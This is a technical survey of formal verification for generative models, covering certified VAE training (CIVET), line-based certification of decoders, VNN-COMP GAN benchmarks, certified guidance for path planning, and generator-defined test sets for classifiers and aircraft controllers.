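For any y′ the attacker chooses, z falls in S with probability at least 1 − δ, and every z in S gives an error of at most T. The error is therefore at most T with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the decoder does outside S. Any S that meets this probability requirement gives a valid bound, but making S larger than necessary usually increases T.

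Take one latent coordinate with a mean between −0.1 and 0.1, a standard deviation of at most 1, and δ = 0.05. Xu and colleagues proved that, for an interval centred on the range of means, the Gaussians with the least probability inside are the widest ones with means at the two ends of the range. By symmetry, only one has to be checked, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. An interval from −u to u works if

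Φ(u − 0.1) + Φ(u + 0.1) − 1 ≥ 0.95,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below t. At u = 1.97 the left-hand side is 0.969 + 0.981 − 1 = 0.950, so the box is about [−1.97, 1.97]. In general, a binary search finds u.

An interval smaller than ±2.06 is enough because the attacker can't see the noise in advance. A mean of 0.1 makes z more likely to overshoot on the right but less likely to overshoot on the left. If the attacker could see the noise and then pick the worse direction, the box would have to reach ±2.06, which extends the range of means by the usual 1.96 at each end.

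For any one image, the noise is independent across the n latent coordinates, so for the box to hold 1 − δ of the probability, each coordinate's interval must hold (1 − δ)^(1/n). With 64 coordinates and δ = 0.05, each interval must hold 99.92%, so the box extends about 3.35 standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, even if the mean can't move.

### Training the VAE to be certifiable

Bounds computed this way on an ordinary VAE are very loose, so Xu and colleagues use certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss. The edges of the box depend smoothly on the encoder's outputs, and T depends on the decoder's weights, so gradient descent can improve both networks together. The encoder learns to map altered images to similar Gaussians, and the decoder to vary less across the box.

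A box that holds 95% of the probability is a poor training target by itself. Its outer parts contain few samples, yet they can determine the worst case, and interval bounds become looser as the box grows. CIVET therefore uses three nested boxes, for δ = 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05, and weights each one by the probability it adds:

loss = 0.65·T₆₅ + 0.15·T₈₀ + 0.15·T₉₅.

T₆₅ is the proved worst error on the box that holds 65% of the probability, and so on. In the one-dimensional example, the boxes reach ±0.94, ±1.29 and ±1.97. If the worst errors on them were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, the loss would be 0.0185, less than a third of the worst error on the largest box. Training adds this loss to the ordinary VAE loss, after a warm-up in which the allowed alteration grows from zero.

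The weights affect only training, since the final certificate still uses δ = 0.05, but training with the smaller boxes improved that certificate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, certified error fell from 0.0219 with the 95% box alone to 0.0153 with all three boxes. The error on unaltered images also fell, from 0.0075 to 0.0062. In wireless tests, adding very small boxes improved performance on unaltered inputs but eventually weakened the certificates, perhaps because such boxes miss too much of the distribution.

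### How much certified training helps

Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. The alteration limit applies to each pixel separately. They certified the networks with a verifier based on the functional Lagrangian, with interval bounds. The certified error is the threshold τ proved for each test image at δ = 0.05, averaged over 10,000 images. The last column gives the result of the more damaging of two attacks, a latent-space attack and a maximum-damage attack.

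| Data and alteration limit | Training | Error on clean images | Certified error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0873 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0102 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0078 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0922 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0386 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0261 |
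| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0340 | 0.0216 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0801 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 |

A decoder that ignored its input and always drew a black square would have an error of about 0.11 on MNIST, and one that always drew mid-grey would have an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The certified errors for ordinary training are worse than these baselines in three of the four settings, so those certificates are practically worthless. CIVET's certified errors are well below the baselines in all four. Its 0.0089 on MNIST is equivalent to seven of the 784 pixels flipping from black to white.

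The gap between the last two columns roughly measures how far the proved bound might exceed the true worst case. For the adversarially trained MNIST network at 0.1, the strongest attack reached 0.0102, but the proved bound was 0.0648. The network may be quite robust, but these interval bounds can't show it. For CIVET, the two values are nearly equal. Its training made the network both harder to attack and easier to verify, as certified training also does for classifiers.

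Certified training raises the error on clean images by 17% on MNIST at 0.1, from 0.0023 to 0.0027, and by 51% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from 0.0041 to 0.0062. Part of this increase may be avoidable. Xu and colleagues also tried a variant that first attacks the image and then propagates only a small box around the attacked version. Its training loss is no longer a proved bound, but one can still verify the finished network properly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the variant reduced the clean error to 0.0054 and slightly improved the certified error, to 0.0151.

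#### Wireless channels

The wireless experiment is closer to an application where an attack would matter. FIRE, the channel estimator mentioned earlier, predicts the channel from a base station to a device using measurements of the channel in the other direction, so the correct output is the true channel rather than the VAE's input. Xu and colleagues reimplemented FIRE and measured its performance as a signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. They allowed alterations of up to 25% of the channel's average amplitude.

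Without an attack, the ordinary network scored 17.79 decibels and the CIVET network scored 15.82, which was still higher than the scores of methods without machine learning. The certified scores were −2.35 decibels for the ordinary network and 13.88 for the CIVET network. At −2.35 decibels, the squared error could be 1.7 times the squared size of the channel, while at 13.88 the squared error is at most about 4% of the channel's squared size.

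The same experiment shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. RAFA, an attack that its designers have carried out with real radio hardware, reduced the ordinary network's score to 5.35 decibels with a 15% limit but only to 10.16 with a 25% limit. The higher limit permits every alteration that the lower one does, so at 25% the attack must have missed much more damaging alterations. RAFA uses one alteration for all inputs, while CIVET's guarantee covers a separate alteration for each. Xu and colleagues suggest that training against this more limited kind of attack could reduce accuracy less.

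#### Comparison with Lipschitz VAEs

Xu and colleagues also trained VAEs with the Lipschitz method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these had a clean error of 0.0112 and a certified error of 0.0267, both more than 70% higher than CIVET's 0.0062 and 0.0153. The results were closer on MNIST with fully connected networks. At a limit of 0.1, the certified errors were 0.0253 for the Lipschitz VAE and 0.0230 for CIVET. At 0.3, the Lipschitz VAE had a slightly lower certified error (0.0486 against 0.0507), but its clean error was about 50% higher.

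This comparison probably favours CIVET because the certification uses interval bounds, which CIVET minimises during training and the Lipschitz method does not. The comparison also limits the alteration to each pixel, whereas the theory of Barrett and colleagues limits the alteration's total length, and they had tested only fully connected networks. CIVET has no equivalent of their global margin, so every new image needs its own run of the verifier.

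CIVET takes longer to train than the other methods, mainly because it passes three boxes through the decoder. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary training took 45 minutes, adversarial training 68, Lipschitz training 73 and CIVET 296. With a single box, CIVET took 86 minutes and still had lower clean and certified errors than the Lipschitz VAE. The networks are small: the encoder and decoder each have three convolutional layers and one linear layer, and the image models have at most 64 latent coordinates.

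### Why this does not certify generation

Reconstruction certificates apply only to images given to the VAE. Generating a new image skips the encoder, so there is no original image to compare the output with, and the reconstruction specification can't be stated.

The certified boxes also cover very little of the prior. Suppose a VAE has 64 latent coordinates, of which 20 carry information and have an encoder standard deviation of 0.1, while the other 44 follow the prior. A box that extends 3.35 standard deviations from its centre then covers at most 26% of the prior in each of the 20 coordinates, or about 2 × 10⁻¹² in all of them together. Ignoring the extra width needed for altered inputs, boxes for 10,000 test images would contain fewer than one in 40 million random draws from the prior. The decoder could therefore behave well inside every box and still produce nonsense for almost all draws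 from the prior.

Training for robust reconstruction can even make generation worse. Barrett and colleagues found that Lipschitz VAEs spread their codes over a much larger region than ordinary VAEs do. A decoder that can stretch distances by a factor of at most 5 needs the codes of two images to be at least 2 apart to produce outputs that are 10 apart. The codes of real images therefore barely overlapped with the prior, and many random samples from the prior landed where the decoder had never been trained. Giving more weight to the Kullback–Leibler term in the VAE loss reduced the problem.

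CIVET appears to have had no direct successor by late 2026. *RST* (2026) also certifies VAEs, but it certifies whether the latent code contains prescribed information. Its certificate depends on the encoder's mean and leaves out the decoder, so it guarantees nothing about reconstructions or generated images.

A box can also cover the distribution used for generation. Random draws all come from one Gaussian, the prior, and a box of ±3.35 in each of 64 coordinates holds 95% of it. In the example above, this box is ten times as wide as a reconstruction box in each of the 20 informative coordinates. The decoder is supposed to produce every kind of image from somewhere inside this box, so training it to vary little across the box would defeat the decoder's purpose.

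## What has been proved about the outputs of decoders and GANs?

A decoder can't be expected to satisfy a property everywhere in a box that holds most of the prior, so researchers have proved properties of generated outputs only over much smaller parts of latent space. The proofs cover line segments between two latent codes, small boxes around chosen latent values, and collections of boxes that an algorithm finds by searching for good outputs.

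### Following a line through a decoder

If e₁ and e₂ are the codes of two images, every point on the line segment between them is e₁ + t(e₂ − e₁) for some t from 0 to 1, so only t varies, however many latent variables the decoder has. A layer's weighted sums turn a straight segment into another straight segment, so a program only has to compute the new endpoints. A ReLU bends the segment wherever its input changes sign. If the input is a at one end and b at the other, with opposite signs, the bend lies a fraction a/(a − b) of the way from the first end to the second. Splitting the segment at every bend gives pieces on which the whole layer is linear.

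An earlier method, ExactLine, repeats these steps layer by layer to compute the exact set of outputs, but in a decoder the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, limits that growth by merging some pieces into boxes. It also records how much of the original segment each piece or box came from.

Their worked example uses images of only two pixels. The decoder has already bent the latent segment into a chain of four pieces through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The pieces have weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so a random point on the latent segment has a 20% chance of landing on the first piece. The weights needn't be proportional to the pieces' lengths, and here the second piece has the same weight as the first but is less than a quarter as long.

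The next layer applies ReLU to both coordinates. The first coordinate changes sign at the midpoint of two of the pieces, so each splits into equal halves.

| Piece before the ReLU | Weight | Pieces after the ReLU | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (−1, 3) | 0.2 | (1, 2) to (0, 2.5), then (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| (−1, 3) to (−1, 3.5) | 0.2 | (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 3.5) to (1, 4.5) | 0.2 | (0, 3.5) to (0, 4), then (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 and 0.1 |
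| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

There are now six pieces. ApproxLine replaces the first five, which lie close together, with the smallest box that contains them. The box runs from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 2 to 4.5 in the second, and its weight is the sum of the five pieces' weights, 0.6. ApproxLine now stores four points (two corners of the box and two ends of the remaining piece) instead of seven. It then propagates the box with interval bounds and the remaining piece exactly.

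Merging discards the positions of the outputs inside the box. At the last layer, ApproxLine therefore adds a box's weight to the lower bound only if the whole box satisfies the property, and to the upper bound if any part does. It can still cut a straight piece exactly where the property stops holding.

In the original example, a classifier chooses class 1 everywhere in the box, so the probability of class 1 is at least 0.6. Merging loosens the bounds when a property holds in only part of the box. For example, the second number exceeds the first throughout the box and on 70% of the remaining piece, so both bounds are 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 and merging loses no precision. But the second number exceeds three times the first in only part of the box and on 15% of the remaining piece, so the lower bound is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 and the upper bound is 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66. Without merging, the method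 would have found the exact probability, 0.63.

The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the boxes that the method can't decide, so the choice of pieces to merge matters. Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine goes along every chain with more than 1,000 points and merges consecutive short pieces. It stops when it reaches a piece that is too long or when it has visited a set share of the points, leaves the next piece exact, and starts again. In the main experiment on faces, only the shortest 2% of pieces in each chain counted as short. If the graphics card ran out of memory, the program restarted with settings that merged more.

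### Results on faces

The face experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and turned 32 or 64 latent values into a 64 × 64-pixel face. A judge network with 24,676 neurons detected the attributes. For pairs of photographs with identical labels, the task was again to bound the share of the line between their codes on which the detected attributes stay the same.

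Over 100 pairs, ApproxLine's bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart, and it took under 30 seconds. Any method that ran out of memory or took more than 60 seconds was given the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. One such failure would have added 0.01 to the average, so ApproxLine must have finished every pair. The exact method's bounds were much wider on average because it ran out of memory, and random sampling, at 99.99% confidence, often ran out of time. A zonotope method was the fastest but proved nothing, as on the handwritten digits.

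Merging made less difference for the digit decoder, which had only 14,512 neurons. The exact method worked on that decoder but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

Another experiment used a photograph and its mirror image. Decoding points along the line between their codes produces images of a head gradually turning. None of the 40 attributes describes the direction of the head, so all of them should stay the same. Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders on one photograph. Two were VAEs and two were adapted from a type of GAN, with 32 or 64 latent values each. Even for what appears to be the worst of the four, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole line. Every attribute they could not prove constant did change somewhere on the line, so the verifier missed none that stayed the same. The GAN-based model with 64 latent values did best. Each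 set of bounds took less than 50 seconds to compute, and the widest gap between lower and upper bounds was under 0.000003.

The moustache experiment described earlier gave similarly tight bounds for "no beard", but it is less clear that the detector's output for this attribute should have stayed the same. A detector that no longer detects "no beard" once a moustache appears may well be right, in which case the proof bounds the change precisely but doesn't reveal an error. These bounds also assume exact arithmetic, and rounding errors in a network of nearly 100,000 neurons could plausibly affect the sixth decimal place.

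A random draw almost never lands on such a line, and points on the line can also be unlike typical draws. Two codes drawn independently from a 32-dimensional standard Gaussian are each about 5.7 from the centre, but the point halfway between them is only about 4 from the centre. Fewer than 1% of random draws are that close.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) is a later version of the work and renames the verifier GenProve. The 2020 title had "of" instead of "with", which fits a change of emphasis. The later version presents generators mainly as a source of realistic changes, such as a different age or hair colour, that a verifier should be able to handle. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also defines changes to an image as directions in a generator's latent space, and it certifies a classifier.

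### Small boxes: the contest's conditional GANs

A box with some width in every latent direction has positive probability. The main public test of proofs about such boxes is the conditional GAN benchmark in VNN-COMP, a verification contest held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. They award 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, deduct 150 for a wrong answer, and give no points for "unknown".

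Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, because existing benchmarks neglected generators. A tool must prove that the discriminator's estimate of a vehicle's distance stays close to the requested distance when that requested distance and four noise values vary slightly. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

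The benchmark has eight networks and 21 problems, with a total time limit of six hours, or an average of about 17 minutes per problem. Some of the networks are convolutional and others are vision transformers. The transformers also multiply computed values together, so a verifier has to bound those products as well as ReLUs. The largest network has far more parameters than the decoders in the ApproxLine experiments.

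| Tool | Proved | Refuted with a counterexample | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Vibecheck tied for first place on this benchmark, although Bak and others wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

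Finding counterexamples was much easier than proving properties. NNV refuted 11 problems and proved none. A tool can refute a property with one bad point, which it can often find by sampling or by following gradients, but a proof requires tight bounds on every layer of the generator and discriminator at once. Only four of the tools that compute such bounds proved a property for any of the GANs. Ladner and colleagues give totals for the whole benchmark, so we can't tell how many of the eight proofs are about the largest networks.

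The designers chose the ranges, and a single bad point in a box is enough to refute a problem, so the 12 refutations don't show that the generators fail more than half the time. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network, so each one shows a real disagreement between the requested distance and the discriminator's estimate.

#### An answer of "proved" without a proof

SobolBox is credited with nine proofs, one more than the winners, but these are not actual proofs. It samples the inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs near the most extreme samples, and reports that the property holds if none of the outputs it found violates it. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox answered all 21 problems on this benchmark. The totals suggest that it declared two false properties true, and that its ninth credited proof was for the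 problem that the other tools left open.

It could receive points for that answer because the contest compares the tools' answers with one another. A tool that wrongly claims a property holds loses points only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name, as a longer-term goal, proofs that a separate program could check. Agate's 18 penalties came at least partly from a late bug that, according to its developer, corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

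#### Comparison with earlier years

The benchmark goes back to 2023, but scores from different years cannot be compared reliably. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification to within a small numerical tolerance. This effectively enlarged the input box, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the inputs had to satisfy the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future contests include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

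*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools. A year later, 13 competed. Of the six additional tools, only Vibecheck proved any property of the GANs.

#### How much the boxes leave out

Suppose the four noise values came from a standard Gaussian and each range were 0.1 wide. Even a box at the centre, where the density is highest, would hold only about 2.5 millionths of the probability. Covering 99% of the probability for one narrow range of distances would take about 13 million boxes of this size, or 150 days of computing at one second per box. A verifier could use larger boxes where the network behaves simply, but the published results don't show how large they could be. Each proof is also only as reliable as the discriminator used to judge the outputs.

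### Searching for safe regions

The proofs so far start with a given region and check whether its outputs are good. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) instead search for regions whose outputs they can prove are good, then restrict the generator to those regions. This changes the distribution of z but not the generator's weights.

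Their generators produce paths for a vehicle, drone or other agent as lists of positions over time. The conditions for a safe path can be written down, so no judge network is needed. They use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators here are "always", for a condition that must hold at every step, and "eventually", for one that must hold at some step. In their simplest task, an agent crosses a U-shaped maze. At every step it must be inside a square that runs from 5 to 45 in both x and y, and outside a wall that occupies x = 20 to 30 and y = 0 to 30.

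The logic also gives each path a score, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score for "always" is the smallest margin over all the steps, and the score for "eventually" is the largest. In the maze, a path that never comes closer than 0.4 to violating any condition scores 0.4, and one that goes 0.2 into the wall scores −0.2. The score changes gradually with z, so one can improve a path by following the gradient, as in ordinary guidance, but this doesn't guarantee that the path will satisfy the formula.

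Certified guidance adds a verifier:

1. Draw a random z and follow the gradient to a latent value whose path has a high score.
2. Put a box around it that extends 0.01 in each direction, and run bound propagation through the generator and the formula together.
3. If the verifier proves that every path from the box satisfies the formula, extend the box by another 0.005 in each direction and try again. Stop when the proof fails or the box touches an earlier one, and keep the last box that passed.
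4. Start again from a new random z, up to 20 times for a GAN and five for a diffusion model.

(The printed pseudocode would never keep a box, because it tests the size that has just failed instead of the last one that passed. The accompanying text describes the intended rule.)

To generate a path, the new model picks one of the boxes with probability proportional to the box's probability under the Gaussian. It then draws each latent coordinate from a Gaussian truncated to the box's range in that coordinate. Every output satisfies the formula, and any two latent values inside the boxes keep the same relative likelihood as before. This works only if the bounds are reasonably tight. Giacomarra and colleagues found interval bounds useless in practice and used CROWN's linear bounds.

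#### Four planning tasks

Besides the maze, the tasks were a left turn at a road intersection, a route to a goal past several obstacles, and a drone flight between buildings. The table shows the share of generated paths that satisfied the formula. After certification, the share was 100% for every model tested.

| Task | GAN, original | GAN, ordinary guidance | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, ordinary guidance |
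|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8% | 100% | 26% | 87% |
| Intersection | 27% | 72% | 36% | 100% |
| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 9% | 56% |
| Drone | 47% | 99% | not tested | not tested |

The original models' figures are low even though some of the training sets contained no violations. In the obstacle task, every training path avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, but only 11% of the GAN's paths did. A generator trained on safe paths can still produce a path that goes through an obstacle, by interpolating between one that passes it on the left and one that passes it on the right.

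Once the boxes had been found, the certified GAN produced 200 satisfactory paths in about half a second, while ordinary guidance took about 20 minutes because it runs a separate search for each path. Finding the boxes takes much longer. One run of the verifier took about two minutes for a GAN, and growing a box from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 19 successful runs and a failed one, or about 40 minutes, although a computer can grow several boxes in parallel.

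A simpler way to get only satisfactory paths is to generate them from the original GAN and discard any that violate the formula, which is easy to evaluate on a finished path. By the paper's timings, this produces 200 good paths in about three seconds, without any verification. Certified guidance is more attractive when good outputs are very rare, when there is no time to retry, or when one wants to know which parts of latent space are safe. In the intersection task, for instance, Giacomarra and colleagues could distinguish the regions that produce left turns from those that produce right turns.

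#### What remains of the original generator

The total Gaussian probability of the boxes is a proved lower bound on how often the original generator satisfies the formula, so the method could in principle verify a chance constraint. Giacomarra and colleagues don't report this total, and it is probably tiny. The GAN in the obstacle task generates 15 steps, and its latent variable has about 15 dimensions. In 15 dimensions, twenty boxes that extend 0.1 from their centers in each direction would hold less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability. If they extended 0.5, they would hold at most about one part in 90,000. The original GAN succeeds 11% of the time, so nearly all of its successful paths would come from outside the boxes.

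The rule for choosing a box can reduce variety further. In 15 dimensions, a box 20% wider than another in every direction holds about 15 times as much probability if the two are in similar positions, so the model would choose it about 15 times as often. This would happen even if the box were wider only because the verifier's bounds happened to be tighter there.

To check whether the certified paths were typical, Giacomarra and colleagues added up the log-likelihoods of 200 latent values under the original Gaussian. They conclude that the certified samples are at least as likely as those from ordinary guidance. This is true in all four GAN tasks but in none of the three diffusion tasks. In the maze, the diffusion totals were −9,810 for certified samples and −8,902 for guided ones. The measure also can't detect a loss of variety, because a model that drew the same typical latent value every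 time would score well. The evidence for variety is a set of plots in which the certified GAN's paths look reasonably diverse.

The guarantee also doesn't fully establish safety. It covers one fixed starting position at a time, and Giacomarra and colleagues leave guarantees for a range of conditions to future work. It covers positions only at each time step, so a path could still cut a corner between steps unless the formula includes a wide enough margin. It also doesn't address whether a real drone would follow the path.

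### Why diffusion models are harder

A diffusion model starts with random noise of the same size as the output and passes it repeatedly through a network that removes some of the noise each time. For verification, the complete sampler is one deep network made of many copies of this network. Loose bounds may be acceptable for a single copy, but the errors multiply from one copy to the next.

A toy sampler shows how fast interval bounds can loosen over repeated steps. Suppose the network estimates the noise in a value x as x/2, and each step subtracts the estimate. The true range halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval bounds put the estimate between −½ and ½ and the difference between −1.5 and 1.5, because they treat x and the estimate as unrelated. The computed range is therefore three times as wide as the true range after one step, 729 times as wide after six, and about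 3.5 billion times as wide after 20. Linear bounds would be exact here, because the toy network is linear. A real network contains nonlinear functions, each of which adds some error, and the wider ranges make the next step's bounds looser still.

Most diffusion samplers also add fresh noise between steps. For a two-dimensional path with 15 positions, the initial noise is 30 numbers. If the sampler takes six steps and adds new noise between them, the verifier would have to handle 180 random numbers. Giacomarra and colleagues avoided this by using a deterministic sampler, in which only the initial noise is random. They note that this greatly reduces the variety of the outputs.

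Even so, each run of the verifier took about 120 minutes, 60 times as long as for a GAN. At that speed, growing one box from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 40 hours. They limited the models to six steps, shortened the paths and relaxed some requirements. They could not run the drone task, which would have needed 90 latent values and more steps to produce good paths. The gradient search also kept returning to the same parts of latent space, so it found fewer places to put boxes.

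A GAN's latent variable can be much smaller than its output, and its generator runs only once per output. A VAE decoder has the same two advantages, and Giacomarra and colleagues expect their method to apply directly to VAEs, though they did not test it on one.

Flow models raise similar problems. They generate outputs by following a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. A computer solves the equation in small steps, and each step runs the network at least once. According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest tool NNV can compute sets of outputs for neural networks defined by such equations, but none of the benchmarks they describe is a diffusion or flow model.

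## What is a proof worth when a generator defines the test inputs?

Researchers also use trained generators to verify other networks. No formula describes how fog, evening light or a turn of the head changes an image, but a generator can learn such changes from examples. The verifier connects the generator to another network, such as a classifier, and proves that the classifier gives the right answer on every image the generator can produce from a given region of its latent space.

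The proof doesn't cover any image outside the generator's range. Anyone who relies on it has to know what the generator can and can't produce, which is a practical reason to certify generators.

### Learning changes from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same room under two kinds of lighting. They train a conditional VAE that takes the original image x as its conditioning input and learns to produce the altered image x′. Once trained, its decoder g defines a set of altered versions of any new image:

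S(x) = {g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r}.

The VAE computes a mean and a standard deviation for the latent variable from x, and ‖z‖ is the distance from that mean in standard deviations. Wong and Kolter call S(x) a learned perturbation set and propose two conditions for a good one:

- **Necessary subset:** for a real pair (x, x′), the set S(x) contains an image within a small distance of x′.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** random draws from the set give x′ a high enough likelihood on average.

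A proof depends on the necessary-subset condition because any real changes missing from the set remain unverified. The likelihood condition matters more when people sample from the set to train a network.

Wong and Kolter proved that a well-trained conditional VAE meets both conditions. For the necessary subset, suppose the decoder's squared error on one pair is at most D on average when z comes from the encoder's Gaussian. If a ball holds a share 1 − α of that Gaussian, some z in the ball must have an error of at most D/(1 − α), since otherwise the ball alone would push the average above D. For example, if D is 0.01 and the ball holds 90%, some z in it has an error of at most about 0.0111. The Kullback–Leibler penalty in the VAE's loss keeps the encoder's Gaussian close to the prior, so this z can't be far from the prior's mean. The smaller the penalty, the smaller the radius r needed to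 include it.

This argument covers one pair at a time. A low average loss over many test pairs doesn't limit the loss on the worst pair, and the theorem gives no guarantee about kinds of change missing from the data. The method also needs paired images, which can be expensive to collect.

We can measure the approximation error directly by searching the set for the closest match to x′. On test pairs, the error averaged 0.005 for 12 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.006 for lighting changes in indoor scenes. Random draws from the sets were further from x′, with average errors of 0.029 and 0.049.

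Attacks within these sets find failures that ordinary testing misses. A classifier trained on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs correctly classified 87.7% of corrupted test images. The classifier's accuracy fell to 37.2% when an attacker could choose the worst image within r = 3.9, a radius that includes half of the latent codes of real corruptions. Training against such attacks raised accuracy under attack to 66.1%, although such accuracy is not a guarantee.

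### Verifying a classifier on everything the VAE can draw

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) connects VAEs of this kind to small classifiers. Its specification requires the classifier to label g(x, z) correctly for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

The main technical obstacle was the decoder's last layer, which often uses a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), to keep each pixel between 0 and 1. The decoder needs 784 sigmoids for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it at zero, but no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear. Earlier tools bounded each sigmoid between two lines and could not tighten those bounds if the proof failed.

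Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only where a failed proof shows that they need to. Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −4 and 4, and the verifier finds an apparent counterexample in which an input of 0 gives an output of 0.55. The real output is 0.5, so the counterexample is false. The method then adds an upper bound made of two line segments that meet at the correct point, for example

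- output ≤ 0.5 + 0.12a for a ≤ 0
- output ≤ 0.5 + 0.25a for a > 0.

This bound holds for the true sigmoid and excludes the false counterexample. The verifier repeats the process until it finds a proof or a real counterexample, or runs out of time. In one test on sheared (slanted) digits, linear bounds alone certified an average radius of 0.104. Adding branch and bound raised this to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157.

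The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they certified for some of the changes they tested, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (digits) | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear (digits) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation (digits) | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog (photographs) | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Blur (photographs) | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These radii are small. A ball of radius 0.5 contains only 12% of the probability mass of a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and even less in higher dimensions. Even if the VAE modeled fog perfectly, most foggy versions of a photograph could lie outside the verified region. Wong and Kolter needed a much larger radius, 3.9, to include half of their corruptions, but they used a different VAE, so the comparison is rough.

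The proofs still showed a difference between classifiers that sampling had missed. Two training methods produced classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on generated sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. At r = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could certify 37.0% of images for one and 73.8% for the other. Training on digits altered by a generator worked best, with 86.6% certified.

The sheared digits have since become a benchmark in the annual verification contest. According to Ladner and colleagues, six tools solved all 72 problems in 2026, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. The benchmark no longer separates the leading tools, but solving it doesn't show how well the VAE imitates real handwriting.

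### A GAN in place of a runway camera

A generator can also stand in for a sensor. Serrano and colleagues did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They trained a decoder to draw the camera's view from the car's distance and angle to the marker, then tried to prove that the network's estimate was always close to the distance given to the decoder. They call this correctness "modulo the decoder". They took the training images from a driving simulator and reduced them to 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels. Even so, the decoder's copies scored only 0.823 on a standard similarity measure where identical images score 1.

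Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues went further and verified a complete control loop in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). A camera on the wing of a light aircraft photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple formula then sets the steering angle. Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN to draw the camera image for any position and heading, with two latent variables for other differences, such as which part of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the GAN to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

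The proof has four steps:

1. Divide all positions within 11 metres of the centre line and all headings within 30° of straight ahead into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image can cause.
3. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to find every cell it could be in one second later.
4. Mark every cell that extends off the runway, then every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, and repeat until no new cells qualify. The unmarked cells are safe.

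The runway extends 10 metres either side of the centre line. The proof guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading is reasonably close to straight ahead. If that heading is within 10° of straight ahead, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The method can't prove safety for some combinations of position and heading near the edge, often because the aircraft would in fact leave the runway. For example, an aircraft 9 metres from the centre line and heading 15° outwards at 5 metres per second moves another 1.3 metres outwards in the next second, which takes it off the runway.

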